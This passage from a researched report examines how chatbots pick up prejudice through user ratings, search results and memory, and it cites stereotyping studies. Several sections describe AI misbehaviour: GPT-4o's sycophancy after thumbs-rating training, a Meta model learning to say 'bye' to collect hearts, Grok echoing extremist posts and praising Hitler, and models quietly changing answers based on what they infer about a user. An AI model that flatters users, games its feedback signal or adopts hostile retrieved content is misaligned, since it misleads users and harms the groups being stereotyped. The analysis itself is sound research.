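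Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example. A user who felt insulted therefore gave the same signal as one who didn't react, which makes a minority's objections even harder to see than with thumbs-down ratings.

Meta then compared three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts each. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, or roughly 128 per 100,000 answers instead of 100. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its answers, up from 0.7%, sometimes when the conversation had barely begun. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the model had learned to say goodbye without anyone asking for this. A stereotype could spread in the same way if it often appeared in answers that people liked for another reason, such as a cheerful tone.

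The heart model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward model to compensate, but safety scores still fell in both versions trained on hearts. The safety reward model was trained on deliberately harmful requests, and it may not react to a mild joke about a minority.

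A better-known case is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

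OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished rolling out the update on Friday, 25 April. On Sunday night the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about a day. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

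OpenAI's accounts concern flattery and agreement and don't mention stereotypes, so any link to stereotypes is an inference, though a reasonable one. People who express a prejudice to a chatbot often hope it will agree, so a model trained to agree in order to get a thumbs up would probably agree with prejudiced users too. Neither account reports a test of this. The accounts also can't establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

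### Reading approval from the next message

Most users never click a rating button, but their next message often contains a reaction. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sorted these reactions into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something missing. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, mostly negative.

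Praise was a poor guide to quality. The requests that came before praise were slightly more toxic than average. When Liu and colleagues read some of them, they found people praising the model for going along with inappropriate requests. Some of this praise was meant to encourage the model to do something harmful next.

Some users ask chatbots for prejudiced content. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined 777,000 English conversations from 2023, most of them from a site where people compare chatbots. In a sample of messages that a moderation filter had flagged for harassment or hate but a word list for abuse of the chatbot had missed, only 8% were aimed at the chatbot. Most of the rest asked for toxic content, including racist stories and jokes. Visitors to such a site like to test its limits, so these requests are probably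 rarer in ordinary use. But a developer who treats every "haha, great" as a sign of quality will end up training the chatbot to repeat some racist jokes that users liked.

The evidence on refusals is less worrying than Meta's experience suggests. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of the answers they sampled and were about as common before praise as before complaints, so angry reactions to refusals were not a large part of the feedback in these logs.

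Researchers disagree about how useful the feedback is. When Liu and colleagues used it to improve a model, its answers got better on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute the mixed results to the testing method, in which an AI judge chooses between two answers. On real conversations, a large model fixed the problem the user had raised in 89% of cases when it saw the feedback and in 70% when it didn't. A small model did so in 53% and 26% of cases. Yet the AI judge often preferred the answer that had not fixed the problem. These figures are approximate because the automatic check for whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations.

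Both sides may be right, because feedback can say a lot about what one user wants and still be bad training data for a model that serves everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. They had a model select the feedback that should apply to everybody who asked the same question, and it selected only 48%. A person checked 165 of these decisions and judged 86% of them correct. A filter like this might exclude a complaint that an answer was too kind to immigrants, if the model classifies the complaint as one person's opinion.

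*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* has no such filter in its basic method. It goes through the model's answer word by word (strictly, token by token) and computes

ln(probability of the word with the user's reply in view ÷ probability without it)

Suppose a model answers that a burglary had "nothing" to do with the neighbours' religion, and the user objects. If the objection lowers the model's probability for "nothing" from 20% to 5%, the word's score is −1.39, and training makes the word less likely next time. If the probability doesn't change, the score is zero and the objection has no effect on training. The danger is therefore greater with a sycophantic model, which would turn more of its users' prejudices into training signals because its probabilities shift more easily when users object.

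The researchers trained small models on 14,000 real conversations in this way. One model's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on a benchmark of general helpfulness, and none of the benchmarks in their main results measured stereotyping. They also show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the satisfaction of the user in the conversation, but that goal does not take into account the people the conversation is about.

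### When users thank the system for failing

Kongsilp's 127 runs of nightly retraining, on shopping and customer service tasks, show that a system can go badly wrong by learning from polite people.

In the shopping experiments, a model handled 30 requests a day in a simulated online shop, and a judge picked its lessons. When the judge had access to the true outcomes, the model's test score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week. In one experiment, the judge was a separate model that was given only the request and the shopper's reaction, and three of the five runs fell to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night.

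Each of the three had learned from one to three conversations in which the shopper politely gave up. In one, the shopper wanted loafers, but the model bought nothing. The shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge gave this the top mark, so the model trained on a failed attempt as if it had been a success. After a few such examples, the model mostly stopped buying things.

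Kongsilp then built a stricter judge that first checked whether a reaction gave a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the earlier judge. After two weeks, four of five runs did nearly as well as those with the true outcomes. But by day 60 these four had fallen to between 9 and 22 points, although at least 90% of their lessons were correct. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, while the run with true outcomes had learned from about twenty. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this caused the decline.

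Across 97 of the shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower after two weeks. The rank correlation (Spearman's rho) was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score. Kongsilp calls the result partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from. The first night gives a fairer comparison because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs whose judge read reactions, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

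In customer service, the stricter judge didn't help, because customers couldn't see the company's database and their thanks were sincere. In these runs, 80% of the lessons were failures for which customers had thanked the system. The larger model's success rate on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2% in 30 days. With true outcomes as the judge, it ended at 35%.

### When the person harmed is not the one rating

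These experiments measure whether a small model can complete a purchase or change a booking, so their numbers don't apply to stereotypes. But the same problem of missing information arises with stereotypes, as when the landlord gave a thumbs up to the larger deposit for Yusuf.

The landlord's case is worse in that the landlord loses nothing from an unfair deposit and may be glad to have it, whereas airline customers lose out when their booking is wrong and would complain if they knew. A landlord could click the thumbs up even knowing that Yusuf always paid on time. A judge that waits for a clear verdict wouldn't catch this, because the landlord's approval is clear.

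Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. This works when mistakes later affect the user, but here the chatbot gets no correction whether or not Yusuf becomes the landlord's tenant. If Yusuf pays the larger deposit and then the rent, the landlord will see no reason to complain about the advice. If Yusuf rents somewhere else, the landlord never finds out what kind of tenant he would have been.

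Users who like the wedding joke have read every word of it, and their ratings accurately reflect what they enjoy. But the ratings don't measure its effect on the people in the joke, most of whom never see the conversation.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that no way of combining different people's preferences is neutral, and that models should learn each person's preferences separately. *UPSHIFT* (2026) is a recent method of this kind. It assumes that people who correct a chatbot are, on average, trying to get an answer they will like better, and it uses each person's past corrections to steer the model for that person alone, without changing its weights. With this approach, other people's votes would no longer lead the model to tell a minority user the wedding joke, and one person's taste for such jokes wouldn't spread to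 strangers. But the landlord would still get advice that suits landlords, and Yusuf would still face the larger deposit.

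## User content that enters through search and memory

A chatbot whose weights haven't changed for months can still repeat a post that someone wrote five minutes ago, if a search puts the post into its context. Stored memories work much the same way, except that the text comes from the user's own past conversations.

### How a post gets into an answer

A chatbot with a search function first turns a user's question into one or more search queries. A search program scores a large collection of posts or web pages against each query and picks the best few. The system copies these into the model's context alongside the question, and the model writes an answer based on both.

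Many search programs match meanings as well as words. They convert the query and each document into lists of numbers, q and d, and calculate

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The score is close to 1 when the two texts are about the same thing and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It doesn't measure whether a post is true or fair. A loaded question tends to bring up loaded posts because their wording matches. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, writing for Australia's ADM+S Centre, simulated "conspiratorial" searches on Google and got links to YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the conspiracies.

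One remark is a tiny share of the training data, but when a search retrieves five posts, each is a fifth of what the search adds to the context. Suppose 20% of recent posts about a small religious group are hostile, and the system picks five at random. The chance that at least one is hostile is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. For a group about which only 2% of posts are hostile, the chance is 10%. Real search rankings aren't random, and a ranking that favours posts with many reactions could make either figure much higher.

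A model with a hostile post in its context may contradict the post or leave it out of its answer, depending on its training and the developer's instructions. In July 2025, Grok's instructions made it much less likely to do either.

### Grok on 8 July 2025

Grok replies to people publicly on X, often in threads that already contain other users' posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces an account of the incident from xAI, which developed Grok. xAI said that at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, it updated some code that prepares Grok's input, and the update brought back old instructions it had stopped using.

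xAI later blamed three of these instructions. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to be afraid to "offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to work out the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third asked for engaging replies, written as a human would write them, that didn't repeat information from the original post.

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and criticised Jewish surnames. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that it also repeated conspiracy theories and old antisemitic tropes. CBS News describes an exchange about that month's Texas floods in which Grok wrongly identified someone as "Cindy Steinberg", who seems not to have existed. Users pointed out the error and noted that Grok appeared to be getting its information from far-right troll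 accounts. Grok admitted the mistake several times but kept making antisemitic comments and referring to Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation.

xAI noticed the replies that morning. The update was live for 16 hours, coincidentally as long as Tay's first run, before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. The company also deleted some of Grok's posts.

xAI apologised a few days later. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* quotes the company's explanation that the update left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", even extremist ones. xAI added that the update was independent of the underlying language model. It said the instruction to match a post's tone led Grok to follow earlier posts in the thread, including hateful ones, instead of refusing or answering responsibly. According to xAI, the demand for engaging replies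 made this worse by steering Grok away from its "core values".

### Does xAI's explanation hold up?

xAI says it found the three instructions through ablations, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see which removal stops the problem. That is a good way to find the cause, but the company's statement gives no results from these tests.

The explanation fits replies in threads that were already hateful, but Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. The historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok introduced the antisemitism in one of the most widely shared examples, where no earlier post in the thread was bigoted and several users argued against it without success. Grok can search for posts outside a thread, so the troll accounts that CBS News mentions may have influenced such replies. But the instruction about offending people could also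 have caused them without any user's post.

xAI's first statement also sits awkwardly with its later one. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes the company as saying on 8 July that X's users helped it to "quickly identify and update the model". If the model wasn't at fault, it is unclear why it needed updating, though the company may simply have used "the model" loosely to mean the whole chatbot.

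The weights matter to the explanation even if nobody changed them that night. An instruction to match someone's tone doesn't contain antisemitic tropes, so Grok got these from the posts in its context, its weights, or both. X says that public posts may be used to train Grok. Users' prejudices could therefore have entered the weights months earlier, and the old instructions could then have made Grok more likely to express them.

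The old instructions were probably the main cause, and users' posts probably supplied some of the content. We can't establish how much unless xAI publishes the full context of the worst replies, including any posts Grok found by searching. Grok's X account later described the chatbot as an "unwitting echo for extremist posts", but a chatbot's remarks about its own code aren't evidence of how the code works.

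### When a chatbot finds its own posts

The July incident soon affected Grok's answers again, this time through search. On 15 July xAI explained that its newer model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when people asked for one it searched the internet and found the viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". An old output had become context for a new one, creating a feedback loop that needs no retraining. Deleting Grok's original posts couldn't prevent this, since screenshots and news reports had already spread the name. xAI then instructed Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of "past Grok".

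In another case, in September 2025, Grok named an innocent Canadian man as the killer of the American activist Charlie Kirk, repeating a claim that started with a fake X account posing as a television station. The case had nothing to do with prejudice, but it shows how far a false post can spread.

### Google's AI Overviews in August 2026

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. According to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, they combine information from across the web and cite their sources, and users can scroll past them but can't turn them off. A prejudiced overview can therefore reach people who never chose to use a chatbot.

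On 20 August 2026, *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) followed up on a Reddit user's discovery that searches such as "I'm alone with an African" produced emergency advice. Other people tried similar searches about more groups. *I am alone with a Muslim* (Islam Channel) compared the answers about a Muslim and an Israeli, and *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) collected examples from the French and American press.

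| Person in the search | Reported answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An African | Lock the door and call emergency services if in danger or feeling unsafe | Tangermann and Christian |
| A Muslim | Leave the area or call 911 if feeling unsafe | Islam Channel |
| An Israeli | An Israeli is an individual like anyone else | Islam Channel |
| An Algerian | Numbers for calling or texting for help if in danger | Hajdari |
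| An Italian | Charm and animated conversation | Hajdari |
| A Briton | Make a cup of tea | Hajdari |
| A Haitian | The person's origin makes no difference | Hajdari |

These were informal tests, and people are more likely to share a shocking screenshot than a dull one. The search researcher Bhaskar Mitra reproduced the warning for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu". He notes in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (2026) that other users had reported similar warnings for other religions. He suggests that results vary with the user, place and time, and that Google may also pick randomly among several likely answers.

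A proper test would run each search many times for every group from the same location. Still, several people independently found differences in the same direction. Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026) reports that the German broadcaster DW got safety warnings for Indian, Colombian and South African men, but not for German or British men. The pattern was probably real, but nobody outside Google knows how often it occurred.

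### Were users' pages the source?

None of these reports traces the warnings to a user-written page, or to any other page. Google told Futurism, which had published Tangermann and Christian's report, that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag, according to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026). That would explain why a search about being alone with someone from Virginia Beach also produced a warning, but not why the answer about a Briton mentioned a cup of tea, since that search also contained "alone". Something else must have made the answer depend on the group.

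That result could have come from the model's weights. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*, tried similar prompts on the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, outside Google's search page. To varying degrees, all three favoured the Western nationalities she tested over several African ones and presented Roma people as dangerous. A prejudice shared by three companies' models is more likely to come from similar training text than from a bad page that Google's search happened to find. Web pages could still have played a part, since chatbots can also search the web.

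A month earlier, Google did blame web pages for a different answer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) describes complaints that AI Overviews answered differently depending on whether users asked if it is OK to want only a white doctor or only a black doctor. Google replied that the response seemed to be "picking up particular web pages". It didn't name the pages, which could have been medical articles or forum posts. After a series of absurd answers in 2024, Google had said it was limiting the use of user-generated content in AI Overviews.

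The most likely explanation for what happened in August is that the word "alone" made a safety warning more probable, and associations in the model's weights determined which groups received it. Users may still be the original source of those associations, since Hajdari points out that such models train on forums and social media as well as news archives. But in that case, users' prejudice entered through training, not search.

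Google could check this by running the same searches without the retrieved pages. If the warnings about Algerians remained, the pages couldn't be the cause. If they disappeared, Google could put the pages back with "Algerian" changed to "Italian" throughout, to see whether the model was following the text or reacting to the nationality.

### What a model infers about its user

A model can also stereotype the person asking the question. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models infer things about their users from ordinary conversation, and whether changing these inferences changes the models' answers.

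The researchers used three small models and about 58,000 conversations, of which 27,000 were real chats and the rest prompts designed to get around safety rules. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user in each conversation, covering 13 attributes such as gender, education and continent. They analyzed the models' answers whether or not they were correct, because a wrong guess about a user can affect how a model responds as much as a right one.

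Next, they looked for these guesses inside the model. As a model processes a conversation, it produces a long list of numbers at each step, its hidden state h. Holmov and colleagues trained a matrix A to compress this into 128 numbers, and a matrix B to add them to the hidden state of another copy of the model that had not received the conversation:

v = A × h (first copy)

new h = old h + B × v (second copy)

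They adjusted A and B to minimize the KL divergence between the second copy's answers to the questions about the user and the original model's answers. The second copy had no other information about the conversation, so the 128 numbers in v had to contain the original model's inferences about the user.

This let them change a guess and observe the result. To make a model treat a user as a woman, for instance, they took the average v for users it had classed as women, subtracted the average for those it had classed as men, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. They ran 4,300 such tests per model, covering all the attributes. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the method changed 78% of the answers about the targeted attribute, while random changes of the same size changed 13%. The gap was smaller in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B, where random changes altered 27% of the answers and the method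 altered about twice as many.

Changes in the model's guesses about the user also affected its ordinary answers. In the paper's examples, a different guess changed the main character of a story and a film recommendation, though the prompt stayed the same, and lowering the user's inferred income from middle to low led to cheaper travel suggestions. Whether the model refused a harmful request also depended on what it had inferred about the user's intentions.

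In Llama, changing one attribute also changed 37% of the answers about the other twelve. The method may just be imprecise, or the model may link the attributes, so that changing its guess about someone's continent also changes its guess about their education. Such a link would be a stereotype in the strict sense, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Many earlier studies put an explicit cue about the user into the prompt, either a plain statement or a stereotypical association. Holmov and colleagues found that such prompts may not represent normal use. They trained detectors on prompts with these cues to read the model's guesses about the user from its hidden state. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.98 or 0.99 on prompts with cues but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Detectors that used the 128 numbers from natural conversations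 scored 0.66 to 0.68 on other natural conversations. A developer who checks for bias only by adding "I am a Muslim woman" to test prompts could therefore miss biases that appear when the model infers the user's religion and gender from a long chat about something else.

The experiment shows that inferences about users can affect answers, but it does not show how often real users get worse advice as a result. The researchers altered the models' internal numbers directly, and the largest commercial models may behave differently. However, Holmov and colleagues cite earlier work in which frontier models changed their behaviour based on who they inferred the user was, and rarely mentioned doing so.

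Some of this adaptation is useful. If a user has said they are vegetarian, a chatbot should suggest vegetarian recipes. If it does so because the user has a Hindu name, it is applying a stereotype. Many Hindus eat meat. The user may never notice, because they don't see the recipes someone with a different name would get.

### One landlord's memory

Memory preserves such inferences, and it can also preserve a user's beliefs about other people. A typical memory system, like BlenderBot 3's, saves short notes about a user and adds the relevant ones to later conversations.

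Suppose a landlord who has had one bad tenant tells a chatbot with memory switched on that Muslim tenants never pay on time. The chatbot might save the note "User has had problems with Muslim tenants paying late." This note turns one tenant into several and makes the landlord's generalization look like a record of experience. When the landlord asks for help with a tenancy agreement a month later, the note goes into the context, and the chatbot suggests stricter payment terms for "higher-risk" tenants. The landlord agrees, and the chatbot saves another note that the user prefers strict terms for such tenants.

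After a few rounds, the landlord has what looks like independent confirmation, though all of it started with one remark. A model that has learned to flatter people for good ratings would make this worse. The weights haven't changed, so someone else asking for a tenancy agreement gets the normal advice. The company's testers would also get the normal advice, because a new test account has no notes. To find the problem, they would have to create accounts with prejudiced histories and compare the advice those accounts get with the advice a new account gets.

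This example is hypothetical, and it is hard for anyone outside the companies that hold the notes to know how often such cases happen. The harm would extend beyond the landlord's account to Yusuf, who would face the stricter terms.

### Faster to change, and faster to return

Prejudice in the context takes effect faster than prejudice in training data, because the model doesn't have to be retrained first. It is also easier to reverse. xAI could stop Grok's replies within a day by disabling the chatbot, then remove the old instructions. Google's answers about nationalities became neutral soon after Futurism contacted the company, and by 26 August HuffPost got generic replies or requests for more context when it repeated the earlier searches. Deleting the landlord's notes would take a moment.

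But these repairs can be narrow. According to Shopifreaks, the search about Virginia Beach still produced the warning after the results for the nationality searches had changed, which suggests that Google fixed particular kinds of search before it fixed the general problem. If the prejudice comes from a web page, the same page can still turn up for a differently worded question after the prejudice has been removed from one answer.

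Rolling back to an earlier model wouldn't help either, because that model would retrieve the same page. The developer has to remove the page from the search results, or give the model instructions and training that keep it from adopting the page's views. xAI fixed Grok by removing instructions. Extremist posts remained available on X, so another careless change to the instructions could make Grok echo them again.

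## Stereotypes in the answers and their effect on readers

An AI system that has learned a prejudice from its users can pass it on to other people through its answers. Some of these answers are openly hostile, as Luda's and Grok's were, and are easy to recognise. Others look reasonable until someone compares them with answers about another group, and researchers have developed tests that do this systematically.

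### How researchers measure stereotypes

In a sentence completion test, a researcher gives a model the beginning of a sentence about a group and counts how often the model finishes it in a hostile way. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) used this method on GPT-3, along with analogies and stories. The test shows what a model writes when its answer is unrestricted. But someone has to decide what counts as hostile, and a program that only scores tone will miss friendly stereotypes. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that texts written by models in this dialect tended to stereotype African Americans, yet had a more positive tone than texts written by people.

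A paired test gives a model the same prompt twice and changes only the group mentioned. The researcher can compare the two answers, or the probabilities the model assigns to the same stereotyped sentence about a gay man and a straight man. WinoQueer, a test for English-language models, uses stereotypes that LGBTQ+ people themselves reported. Pairing rules out many other explanations for a difference, but the test can only find stereotypes on its list, and the right list varies by country. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), a Dutch version, cites surveys in which 95% of people in the Netherlands said they accept homosexuality, but 42% felt uncomfortable seeing affection between men, a discomfort that a list of openly hostile statements would miss.

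Another kind of test uses a question that the text doesn't answer, like Elle's question about whether a Christian or a Muslim planted a bomb. A second version adds the missing fact, to check whether the model follows the evidence or the stereotype. But a model can pass by learning to answer "nobody can tell" whenever a question looks like a test. The same model might still suggest a larger deposit for Yusuf, because a landlord's request for advice doesn't look like a test.

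Naming the group can also prompt a model to be careful. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that rejects the premise when someone asks whether men are better at leadership. Some tests therefore only imply the group, through a name or a dialect, or disguise what they are measuring. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) did the latter by adapting the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer people's associations from how quickly they sort words. The model receives a list of words and writes one of two group labels next to each. Its score is

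share of one set of words given the stereotyped label + share of the opposite set given the other label − 1

Suppose a model has to label each of five pleasant and five unpleasant words "Muslim" or "Christian". If it labels four of the unpleasant words "Muslim" and three of the pleasant words "Christian", its score is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. A score of 1 means every word matches the stereotype, and 0 means no overall bias. The test forces the model to make choices that users rarely ask for, so a high score doesn't show how often ordinary answers are biased.

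All these methods measure a model at one moment. A researcher would have to repeat the same test after each update to find out what a self-learning system has learned from its users. The studies of religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation below tested finished models, so they show which stereotypes the models had, but not whether the models had learned them from users.

### Recent models and the effect of reasoning

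In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested whether reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, changes the result of the word association test. They gave the test to models from four companies, using 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and ran each test 50 times.

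| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without reasoning, o3 with it) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the bias in the OpenAI and Claude models but made no significant difference in the other two. The OpenAI comparison is less controlled because it involves two different models.

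Apsel and Jones then tried neutral words that usually appear alongside positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning didn't reduce these associations, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. A likely explanation is that a model with time to reason recognises a well-known stereotype and avoids it. This would explain why reasoning helped most with the notorious stereotype linking Black people to guilt, and least with skin tone, where words like "dark" and "light" also have meanings unrelated to people. If the explanation is right, reasoning may do little to reduce prejudices that are harder to recognise.

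### Findings on religion

According to *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), 66% of the GPT-3 completions about Muslims that Abid and colleagues collected mentioned violence. For Christians, Jews, Buddhists and other religious groups, the figure was between 5% and 15%.

OpenAI then released a version of GPT-3 with extra training against biased and toxic output. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, repeated the experiment on it and got few violent completions and only a very weak bias. But when they replaced each religion's name with first names common among its followers, violent completions increased sharply, and the bias against Muslims was stronger again. The extra training had worked mainly for prompts that named the religion, so it would probably help less when a landlord asks about "Yusuf"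 without mentioning his religion.

The names of Muslim celebrities known for something peaceful led to fewer violent completions than ordinary Muslim names. Hemmatian and Varshney suggest that information about an individual can make a model less likely to repeat the stereotype. This would help famous people more than prospective tenants, about whom a model usually has less information.

The problem did not end with GPT-3. Apsel and Jones included stereotypes about Islam and Judaism among their 15, though their averages also cover race, gender and health. Google's warnings in August 2026 about being alone with a Muslim suggest that a product people use every day still associates Muslims with danger. Religious bias can also appear without any insult. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites a study in which models simulated debates between a Christian, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Jew,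 and the Christian won disproportionately often in Arabic, English and Russian.

### Findings on ethnicity and sexual orientation

In 2024 UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, published a study of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all of which are now old. It was mainly about women, whom one model described in domestic roles four times as often as men. Workplace Insight's *UNESCO study reveals evidence of regressive stereotypes in LLMs* (2024) reports that the study also found racial stereotyping and homophobia.

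The more recent evidence on ethnicity includes Apsel and Jones's five racial stereotypes and the informal searches in which Google's answers presented an Algerian as a danger and a Briton as someone to have tea with. The most detailed evidence comes from Hofmann and colleagues' experiments on African American English, described below.

Apsel and Jones provide no figures for sexual orientation, because none of their 15 stereotypes covers it. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) tested three small models on questions in Filipino. The stereotypes it found ranged from the idea that gay people like fashion and gossip to the idea that people who aren't heterosexual are paedophiles. The result shows that such prejudices occur in models people can download. It doesn't show how common they are in the products most people use, because the models tested are much less capable than the leading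 chatbots.

Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, tested seven models in English and Spanish. The models consistently had more negative associations with transgender people about appearance, risk and truthfulness, which a developer who checked only for insults would have missed.

### What a dialect tells a model

Covert stereotypes are those that appear in a model's judgments when a group is only implied. The best-known study of them is Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues' *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). It adapts the matched guise test from linguistics, in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. In the adapted test, a language model reads two texts instead.

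One text might begin "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", in African American English, and the other "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", in Standard American English. The researchers put each into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to adjectives like "lazy" and "intelligent". Neither prompt mentioned race. For matched texts, an adjective's association with African American English is the average of

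ln(probability after the African American English text ÷ probability after the standard text)

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after the first text and 0.2% after the second, the score for that pair is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. A negative score would link the word to Standard American English.

Hofmann and colleagues did this with 2,019 tweets and their translations. They also used unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because real job applicants don't write the same thing in different dialects. They tested 12 versions of five models and compared the results with the Princeton Trilogy, a series of American studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which people chose five adjectives to describe an ethnic group. Other researchers repeated the exercise in 2012.

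| Who made the association | Five strongest associations with African Americans or their dialect |
|---|---|
| People in 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People in 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2, race named | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| GPT-2, dialect only | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4, race named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
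| GPT-4, dialect only | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any that researchers had recorded among people, even in 1933. But when the prompt named African Americans, most of the models gave associations that were more positive than any recorded among people.

Hofmann and colleagues found that single features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to produce the stereotypes, and that texts with more of these features produced stronger ones. They also tested Appalachian English and texts full of errors, and found that a general bias against unusual English couldn't account for the results.

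The researchers also had the models make hypothetical decisions. The models linked speakers of African American English to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and speakers of Standard American English to jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they sentenced 27.7% of the speakers of African American English to death and 22.8% of the others. One small model did not follow this pattern for death sentences.

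No court decides cases this way, so these percentages don't predict real verdicts. The jobs experiment is closer to real use, because some employers already use AI to analyse applicants' social media posts.

### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They scored each model's five strongest associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

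| How the prompt indicated the group | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It named African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| It used their dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The journal article omits the minus sign from the first number, but the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), includes it. A negative number fits both the reported statistical test and the adjectives, which include "aggressive" and "lazy".

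The scores improved greatly when the prompt named the group, but when it only used the group's dialect, the change was small and could easily be due to chance. Larger models processed African American English better than smaller ones. They also showed less prejudice when the prompt named African Americans, but more when it only used their dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism without removing it. Put less dramatically, raters corrected the racism they could see. Common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally, so training did not target the model's associations with each dialect.

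GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of feedback. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested this more cleanly by measuring the same models before and after preference tuning. They applied three tuning methods to Llama 3 8B and one to Mistral, another small model. The associations with dialect kept almost the same pattern, while those with named racial groups changed more easily. Translating the feedback data into African American English didn't solve the problem either.

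Llama 3 initially linked both very bad and very good traits to African American English and neutral ones to Standard American English, a pattern somewhat different from the one Hofmann and colleagues had found. But when the two sets of tweets had different content, nearly every version linked African American English to less prestigious jobs.

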